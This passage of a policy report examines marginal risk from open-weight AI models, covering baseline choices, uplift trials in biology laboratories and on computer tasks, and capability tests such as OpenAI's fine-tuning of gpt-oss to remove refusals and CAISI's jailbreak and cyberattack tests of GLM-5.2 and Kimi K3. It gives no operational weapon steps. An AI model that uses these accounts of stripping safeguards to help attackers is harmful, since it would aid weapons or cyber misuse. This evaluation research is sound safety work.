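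Total risk also depends on how many people try. If 100 people each have a 1% chance, the expected number of successes is 1. Suppose that a model doubles the chance to 2%. If the same 100 people try, the expected number is 2. If the model's availability also persuades another 100 people to try, it is 4. With N0 attempts before the release and N1 after it, the number of successes added is:

N1 × p1 − N0 × p0 = N0 × (p1 − p0) + N1 × p1 − N0 × p1

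In the example, people who would have tried anyway account for one of the three added successes, and newcomers account for the other two. An experiment can estimate p0 and p1 for its participants, but it provides almost no information about the number of attackers. That number matters especially for open-weight models, because a free download that needs no account may attract people whom a monitored service would deter. A full estimate would also weight each success by the harm it does.

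### The baseline problem

All of these sums depend on p0, which depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes several baselines, including the technology of an earlier year, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates pre-AI baselines, which leave out modern AI systems, from post-AI baselines, which include the most dangerous ones already available. The paper reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which type they meant.

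The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Suppose that a new open-weight model gives an attacker a 2% chance of success. If the attacker would have a 1% chance with the internet alone, the model doubles it. If the attacker could already reach 1.9% with an existing open model, the new one raises the chance by about a twentieth. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a pre-AI baseline. It estimates the risk without language models from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement, then adds the models' contribution. Bengio and colleagues include existing models in the baseline, which leads to the smaller figure.

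A serious weakness of a post-AI baseline is that it rises as new models are released. If the chance of success starts at 1% and each of five releases raises it by 15% relative to the release before, it ends at about 2%.

| Release | Chance of success | Rise over previous step | Rise over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | – | – |
| 1 | 1.15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 1.32% | 15% | 32% |
| 3 | 1.52% | 15% | 52% |
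| 4 | 1.75% | 15% | 75% |
| 5 | 2.01% | 15% | 101% |

A rule might block any release that raises the risk by more than 20%. If regulators compare each model with the one before, all five pass, even though together they double the chance of success. If regulators compare each model with the starting point, the second release fails.

Steps this small are also hard to detect. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, an experiment would need about 74,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.15%. Even for a much easier task, where success rose from 40% to 46%, an experiment would need more than 1,000 in each group. Researchers could run a careful trial of every release, find no significant difference each time, and miss the doubling.

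The doubling is not inevitable, because real releases may add nothing and better defences could lower the chance of success in the meantime. But a test that measures only the latest step cannot show whether defences have done so.

The problem is worse for open weights, because earlier releases stay available permanently. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy" to make each open release depend on a comparison with the last. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing a new model with existing tools and closed models, but they also want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the threshold for release.

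A fixed baseline is also flawed, because by 2030 a comparison with the technology of 2023 would attribute to each new model all the risk that earlier models had created. A developer could not publish a near-copy of a model that millions of people had already downloaded, even though stopping it would make nobody safer.

### When equivalents are already available

Defenders of the moving baseline have a strong reply. If the fifth developer in the example withholds its model, the chance of success stays at 1.75% rather than returning to 1%. If somebody else has already published an equivalent model, withholding does not prevent even the small further increase. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to open, which limits what a single developer can achieve by holding back. A single state faces much the same limit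 because it cannot regulate every developer.

Leading companies have written versions of this reply into their policies. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to competitors' models in this way. OpenAI's framework, for instance, allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It would also have to stay more protective than the other developer.

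Under the state laws, a large developer whose published framework contains such a clause could use it and still comply.

Williams and colleagues doubt that the total risk stays the same when another company weakens its safeguards. For the risk of misuse to stay the same, attackers would have to know about the dangerous model already available, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The authors consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, since models have different strengths. An attacker might also choose a famous model over an obscure but more capable one, in which case the famous model's safeguards would still protect people.

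The reply is most convincing when an equally capable open-weight model is already on the internet, because outsiders can test that model directly with its safeguards removed, and an attacker can download it today.

The marginal risk argument is weaker when the equivalent model is closed. The comparison should then be with the help an attacker can get from the closed model despite its refusals, monitoring and bans. Kapoor and colleagues rightly caution against assuming that those protections work. But if the protections work even partly, an open model with the same abilities adds risk.

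The marginal risk argument is weakest when no equivalent model is available yet. If a company releases a model six months before a rival releases a comparable one, attackers gain six months of access they would not have had. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies measure marginal risk against the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

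Even when a true equivalent exists, marginal reasoning can excuse every developer at once. Suppose that two developers publish equally dangerous models in the same week. Each can truthfully say that withholding its own model would have changed nothing, yet if both had held back, the danger would not have arisen. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each operator liable.

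This is a good reason not to treat "others have already done it" as a complete defence, but a weaker reason for one state to block one release, because blocking it prevents the harm only if the other developers hold back too.

### How the statutory baseline differs

The public-information exclusion in the state laws sets a baseline of its own, which counts public sources but no foundation models.

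Suppose an existing open-weight model can explain why an experiment keeps failing, and no book, paper or human-written website gives the same advice. A company then releases a new model that gives identical advice. If a researcher counts existing models in the baseline, p0 equals p1, so the absolute uplift is zero, the relative uplift is 1, and this output adds no marginal risk. The exclusion in the statutes does not apply, however, because the only public source is a foundation model. If the advice amounts to expert-level help with a weapon and the risk meets the rest of the definition, it is still a catastrophic risk. The developer might answer that its model would not "materially contribute" to an attack when the attacker could get the same help elsewhere, and a court would have to decide whether that wording allows existing models to be taken into account.

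Conversely, the exclusion might cover a model that reproduces an obscure document from a public archive, even though that model could help a novice considerably more than a search engine would.

The statutory baseline is therefore close to a pre-AI one, although it moves as people publish new work. In the example of the five releases, the last developer could not subtract what the earlier models already explained. The statutory baseline therefore avoids a problem with a post-AI baseline, which allows risk to accumulate slowly. It also does less damage than a fixed baseline would in a release ban, because these laws require companies to assess and disclose catastrophic risks but still let them publish.

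NTIA made a similar distinction when it said that existing open models matter mainly for policies that restrict weights. A state needs a fixed baseline to learn how much danger has built up. It also has to consider what people can already download when deciding whether blocking a particular model would help.

### Who gains from a model

p0 and p1 are not the same for everyone. Someone with no training may fail at almost every stage, while an organised group may already have the skills and lack only time. The invented figures below show how who gains most depends on the way the gain is measured.

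| | Novices | Trained individuals | Organised groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 1,000 | 100 | 5 |
| p0 | 0.01% | 1% | 20% |
| p1 | 0.1% | 3% | 30% |
| Relative uplift | 10 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Absolute uplift | 0.09 points | 2 points | 10 points |
| Expected successes added | 0.9 | 2 | 0.5 |

Novices have the largest relative uplift and organised groups the largest absolute uplift, but trained individuals add the most expected successes. That last result would change with a different guess about the number of attempts. It would also change if successes were weighted by the harm they cause, since an organised group might do far more damage when it succeeds.

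Developers rarely specify which of these people they have in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* surveyed the safety policies of twelve frontier developers as of April 2026. OpenAI's policy refers to novices, defined as people with a basic relevant technical background, and Microsoft's separates people with a general science education from experts with doctorates. The coding company Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for either weapons or cyberattacks. The paper adds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published little on the subject, although they have the least control over their models after release.

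The proposed taxonomy describes an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would make marginal-risk claims easier to compare. A finding of "no significant uplift" for virologists with a laboratory, for example, does not establish the same for students with a laptop, or the reverse.

With open weights, skilled teams can also affect what other groups can do, by sharing copies of the model that lack safeguards. A developer that tests only what a novice can get from the original model may therefore underestimate p1 for novices.

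The state laws refer to "expert-level" help without specifying who receives it. A developer could test how much its model helps doctoral-level biologists, who already have much of that expertise, and report little added risk. Testing the same model with undergraduates might produce quite different results.

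## Experiments on whether AI helps people do dangerous work

An uplift study measures how much a model helps people, such as undergraduates, by setting two groups the same task and giving only one of them AI. In the notation of marginal risk, the success rate is an estimate of p0 for the group without AI and of p1 for the group with it.

In the best studies, researchers assign access to AI at random. Otherwise, the more able people might end up in one group, and the researchers would mistake their ability for the effect of the model. The people who score the work should also not know which group produced it.

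The control group can use the internet but not AI. Someone planning an attack already has search engines, online textbooks and instructional videos, so a comparison with people who had none of these would overstate how much the model adds. The classroom exercise that California legislators cited had no group with internet access but no AI.

### The first planning studies

The early controlled studies tested planning, which is cheaper and safer to study than laboratory work. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published a study in which 15 small teams planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability. The models dated from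 the summer of 2023, and their refusals hindered some participants. Refusals would be less of an obstacle with an open-weight model.

OpenAI published a similar study the same year, *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation*, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. The participants with AI used a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. On a 10-point scale, AI raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. Still, the larger gain among experts was a hint that novices might not be the people models help most.

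Both studies stopped at a written plan, which left open whether a novice with a model could do the physical work.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest public test of that question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people who spent eight weeks in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions. About four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques.

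The experiment randomly assigned 77 people to a group with access to AI and the internet, and 76 to a control group with access to the internet alone. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The models ran without the safety classifiers that screen requests and answers. The control group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but the network blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Nobody in either group could ask another person for technical help.

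The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers kept the tasks unconnected and chose a virus that does not cause disease. Staff gave participants a goal, safety training and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions on how to do the tasks. Participants could try as often as they liked.

Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, which was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded at all three.

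| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Relative uplift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing human cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring genetic material | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
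| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell growing came closest to significance. If AI made no difference, a gap that large in its favour would turn up by chance about 6% of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5%. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

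This is reasonable evidence that AI helped with growing cells. But the researchers tested several tasks without a statistical correction, which weakens the evidence because it makes it more likely that at least one result would be statistically significant by chance.

Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. For 21 of the steps, the share who reached it was larger in the AI group. In a statistical model, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

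Results for the 21 steps are not independent, because if more people in one group start a task, that group tends to stay ahead at the later steps. Some steps also record activity whether or not the work is correct. In the DNA task, for example, the AI group requested its first materials sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

### Why nine completions settle so little

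Only nine people completed all three core tasks. If two more people in the AI group had done so, the completion rates would have been 7.8% with AI and 6.6% without, reversing the direction of the headline result.

The relative uplift for the whole core sequence was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

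The researchers had expected many more people to finish. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would do so. In a companion survey, biologists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, a study would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, and Active Site had fewer than 80 in each.

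Because so few people had completed the tasks, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. This added analysis deserves less weight than a measure registered in advance.

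The interval includes 1 and extends to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference, or it may have more than doubled a novice's chances at a typical task. The trial therefore neither shows nor rules out a material effect, but it counts against claims that mid-2025 models made novices five or ten times as likely to succeed at such tasks.

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and had a researcher on the trial team, reports that the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters, and that several lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents' risk forecasts converged after they saw the result and each other's predictions.

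The trial also left out parts of a real project. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous piece of work. A real attacker would have to obtain the supplies and connect the tasks. A model might help with some of this, or people whom the model had helped in the laboratory might still fail at these extra stages.

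A smaller laboratory study had similar but even less conclusive results. In *Measuring Skill-Based Uplift from AI in a Real Biological Laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) had ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory attempt a routine genetic-engineering exercise with and without AI. People with AI tended to do better, but the difference was not significant, and with so few people it hardly could have been. If, for example, four of five people succeed with AI and one of five succeeds without it, the difference is still not significant by the usual test.

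### Novices at a computer

The results look very different on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, which are sets of test questions and exercises. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, typically one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

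Overall, AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a gain of about 12 percentage points. This made them about 3.4 times as accurate. Zhang and colleagues report "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The effect is still large, and the interval around the odds ratio, from 2.63 to 6.87, lies well above 1.

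On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, the novices' score rose from 10.4% to 41.3% with AI, compared with 31.0% for the experts. In molecular biology, the experts still scored higher, with 32.5% compared with 25.3% for novices using AI. These comparisons somewhat favor the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas the study was designed to give the novices ample time.

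AI made a clear difference on all but one of the eight benchmarks. The exception was a long virology design exercise, in which the internet group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. The researchers had given everyone the published paper behind the exercise, and they suspect this removed the model's advantage because people no longer had to find the source themselves. If so, some of the uplift on other tasks may have come from finding public information quickly, which is the kind of help that the state laws' public-information exclusion was written to discount. However, on this benchmark the organisers accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer.

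The study has other weaknesses. All the results on written questions come from ten people, some participants had experience in testing language models, and a few found questions from two of the benchmarks online. None of these problems seems large enough to explain a threefold rise in accuracy. It is harder to tell how much a correct written answer helps someone who has to carry out the work.

### Trials by AI developers

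AI companies have run their own trials, mostly of planning. Anthropic tested novices with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon as notable, and say it contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter protections. But Anthropic reported that even the best plan in its early 2025 tests contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

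Later trials tested experts. In a 2025 test of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task with the model as with the internet alone. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the company's published report on the model's abilities and risks) describes a trial with 33 similarly qualified biologists, who scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it, a significant difference. The assessors judged none of the plans fully viable. These trials are small, and a company was testing its own product, but they suggest that people with training gain a lot from recent models.

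In a much bigger study by Amazon, Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 novices to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in a controlled exercise. Some participants had a model that Amazon had not yet released from the start, and some never had it. A third group planned with the internet on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Experts then scored each plan without knowing which group its author was in.

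Gupta and colleagues counted an uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and equalled at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological plans showed the least uplift. The standard is strict, so a model that did not meet it may still have helped somewhat.

In the same study, experts judged the model's instructions to be at expert level or better in 69% of the chemical plans and 19% of the biological ones, although neither kind of plan showed material uplift. A model can evidently write like an expert and still add little to what a novice finds online. This matters because the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk refers to "expert-level" help with a weapon. A developer that measured only the quality of its model's answers could report a serious danger where an uplift study would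 find a small one.

### Why laboratory and screen results differ

The Active Site study and the one by Zhang and colleagues both used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models do not explain why their results differ. The difference must come from what people had to do, how they used the models, or how small an effect each study could detect.

One candidate is hands-on skill. Participants in both arms of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hand movements and the appearance of healthy cells are easier to learn from a video than from text.

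But lack of practice was a weaker barrier than many experts had assumed. More than half of the internet group grew human cells, a task that people usually learn from a mentor. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue from their own laboratory experience that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, and that biosecurity specialists rely too much on novices' inexperience to prevent misuse. Active Site's figures support this argument for cell growing, but less so for the later tasks, at which more than four in five people failed.

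Novices also had trouble using the models well. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% alone, about twice the score of novices using AI. Benchmark questions already state the problem in technical language, whereas a novice in a laboratory must first notice that something is wrong and then describe it.

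In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a picture might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. METR suggests that the trial may therefore have underestimated what more practised users could do. The evidence for this is mixed, because participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells.

Errors by the models probably account for much of the gap. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at a stage of the DNA task that needed no manual skill, in which participants had to choose which materials to combine and how.

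Active Site recorded that 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials, but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task. The notebooks showed that many people had also requested wrong materials and then used a wrong combination, while others had picked the wrong method. Only 29 people had made choices that could have worked, which puts the success rate at 41% (12 of 29). Poor bench skills were therefore less of an obstacle than the 21% rate suggested.

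Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the lab work anyway. Their figures cover only the AI group, so they do not show how often the internet group made the same mistakes. Still, the reanalysis weakens the argument that the need for manual skill will keep protecting against misuse however good the models become. The team found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better.

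Novices have trouble catching such errors. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people who said they were completely certain of their answers scored an average of only about 45% with AI and 35% without it. A confident mistake that loses one mark in an exam can set laboratory work back by a week.

Participants also had only eight weeks. The AI group was further along at almost every step when the trial ended, and with a few more months, more people in both groups might have finished. It is therefore hard to guess whether a longer trial would have widened the gap, but it would have produced more completions and a narrower interval.

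A laboratory trial with 2026 models would settle more than further argument about the earlier trial, but in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work. The evidence on newer models comes from planning exercises like Anthropic's and from checks of the models' advice. Both suggest more uplift than Active Site found, but they don't show what a novice would achieve in a laboratory.

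### What carries over to open-weight models

Participants in the Active Site trial used closed models without safety classifiers. Their situation was close to that of someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it without added safeguards, so the trial is fair evidence of how much an equally capable open model would help.

A model with its classifiers turned off is not exactly equivalent to an open model, because it keeps its refusal training, whereas the user of an open model can remove both. This difference probably mattered little in the Active Site trial, since the tasks were harmless. The trial also did not test what a skilled user could do by fine-tuning an open model on biological data or connecting it to specialised software. But a novice who had to set up a large model alone might get less from it than the participants did, since they had a finished product and four hours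 of training.

Amazon's study shows why it matters which version of a model researchers test. After finding material uplift in the radiological plans, the company trained the model further and updated the system that moderates its output. In a second test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. If Amazon had planned to publish the weights, the first test would have been the better guide, because users might have undone both changes.

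In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants with AI used models with their ordinary safeguards on, and 89.6% of them gave no sign of difficulty in getting past those safeguards. If safeguards on closed models were that weak in 2025, an equally capable open model would have added less risk than its critics feared. But the figure is based on what participants wrote about their work, and some of their questions may never have triggered a safeguard, so it does not measure how often the safeguards failed.

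The control groups in these trials had no AI, so the trials measure how much AI helps compared with having none. They cannot show how much a new release adds to what existing models already provide. Researchers could test that by giving the control group an existing open-weight model and the other group the new one. The difference between the groups would probably be smaller, so the trial would need more participants to detect it.

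Trials can also take too long to inform a release decision. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, comparable to that of a leading biology benchmark, but four people worked on it for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Companies usually release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it.

METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. If a trial revealed a danger, the developer could tighten its safeguards. METR adds that this works only if a release can be meaningfully reversed, and the release of weights cannot.

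Results from closed models without classifiers carry over fairly well to open models, so researchers could partly avoid this problem by running trials on the most capable closed models and having results ready before open models reach the same level. The Active Site results appeared about eight months after the trial began. If open models trail by less than that, results from a similar trial would arrive after developers and legislators had to decide.

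None of these trials measured help with cyberattacks, where the model can do much of the work itself and a novice doesn't need manual skill.

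## Tests of what open models can do

A capability test measures what a model can do by itself. Researchers give the model questions to answer, or a practice network to break into, and score the results. A high score doesn't guarantee that the model will help people, because they may ask the wrong questions or fail to carry out good advice.

A high test score is stronger evidence of danger in cybersecurity than in biology. A model that can run commands can carry out much of a cyberattack during the test itself, but a biological attack would still require someone to do laboratory work.

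Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the institute Mila, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, because it refuses, or because the testers gave it poor tools. A low score is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability if the testers tried hard to get a high one. For an open-weight model, they need to try roughly as hard as a determined user would after downloading it.

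### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, has questions about laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. The test covers practical knowledge that could help with misuse, and researchers usually learn much of this knowledge by working in a laboratory.

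Each question lists between four and ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Random guessing would be right at most about 7% of the time, compared with 25% on an ordinary question with four options.

The current version has 279 questions. Experts scored 21.1% on the 107 that need no images. The American developer Reflection gave the same 107 questions to 13 open-weight models for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied its own model, Beam. Among the leading models, GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro 52%, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 50.5%, all more than twice the experts' score.

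That doesn't make them twice as useful as an expert in a laboratory. OpenAI's o3 had also beaten most experts at this kind of troubleshooting, yet it was one of the models that gave novices no significant advantage in the Active Site trial.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Many developers test only the version of a model they plan to release, often by counting how many harmful requests it refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these tests miss what attackers can do with fine-tuning. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the team fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least $1 million worth of computing power, who could improve an existing model but not train a comparable one from scratch.

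The team first trained the model to stop refusing, and its refusal rate fell to almost zero with little loss of ability. For biology, they then trained it to answer specialist questions, find errors in laboratory protocols and use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve hidden text.

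The researchers compared the results with those of o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 trained not to refuse.

In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four main tests and one point above it on the other. On SecureBio's tests, which included the virology test, it performed about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than R1 with a browser. It was generally the strongest of the open models. But without the extra training or a browser, gpt-oss was not a large advance, because another open model already scored about as high on most tests.

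In cybersecurity, fine-tuning barely helped, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The team blamed most of gpt-oss's failures on general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches too early.

OpenAI had asked two questions before the release. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level, so a model that performed no better than o3 was probably below it too. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues concluded that it might add a little, but not significantly, and they say the findings contributed to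 the decision to publish the weights.

The study is good evidence that an attacker in August 2025 could not easily have made gpt-oss much more dangerous than o3, because OpenAI used its own best training methods, which few attackers could match. But the conclusion about real-world danger depends on whether OpenAI classified o3 correctly, and nobody measured how much the fine-tuned model helped people. The team also acknowledged that its training data was limited and its software tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of the model.

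The comparison with other open models has the opposite weakness. The team did not fine-tune those models, so it underestimated their worst-case abilities and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

Wallace and colleagues also warned that risk could build up over a series of releases, and thought that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

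Government bodies also publish tests of leading open models. In 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. Z.AI released the model on 16 June, and CAISI completed its assessment 22 days later. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, as a private user could.

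CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Overall, it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in cybersecurity about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The gap between GLM-5.2 and newer closed models varied a lot from test to test.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
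|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| Developing attacks on known software flaws | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.8 on the science questions, which are public and fairly easy for all four models. It was far behind on a software-rewriting test that CAISI has not published. CAISI also found it significantly weaker at coding than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that could not have been in GLM-5.2's training data, although Z.AI had placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding.

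CAISI also tested the model's built-in safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around refusals). But it never refused to develop attacks on known software flaws, something defenders also do, when the testers gave no malicious reason.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results show only how willing the model was to help. Because users can remove the model's refusals, CAISI regards these results as a minimum estimate of how easily someone could misuse it.

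An earlier evaluation of another Chinese open model, Kimi K2.5, also found strong abilities and weak refusals. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes the study, which researchers from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University and other institutions released in April 2026. The study compared Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Kimi's dual-use abilities were similar to those of the two American models, but it refused significantly fewer requests related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Some of the researchers had a link to Anthropic, which competes with Kimi's developer, Moonshot.

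### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In July 2026 CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, using two main tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scores how far it gets towards taking control of the target. The other is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

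The table takes its step counts and completions from UK AISI / CAISI (2026) and its ExploitBench scores from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), which gives more exact figures.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks with full success, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
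| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench two weeks earlier, so differences of a few points mean little. The gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models is much too large to explain this way. Full success on ExploitBench means running any code the attacker chooses on the target, which Kimi K3 never did.

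Kimi K3 completed the full attack on the simulated network only once, but UK AISI / CAISI still concluded that the model can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, once someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no staff trying to stop the attack, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers had deliberately left open.

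The agencies tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. CAISI had done the same in its capability tests of GLM-5.2's closed rivals, although it left the models' refusal training in place. The scores of 76.2% and 32.2% compare what the models can do. Ordinary customers get the American models with the safeguards on, so the difference in what an attacker could get from the models may be smaller than the difference in scores. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

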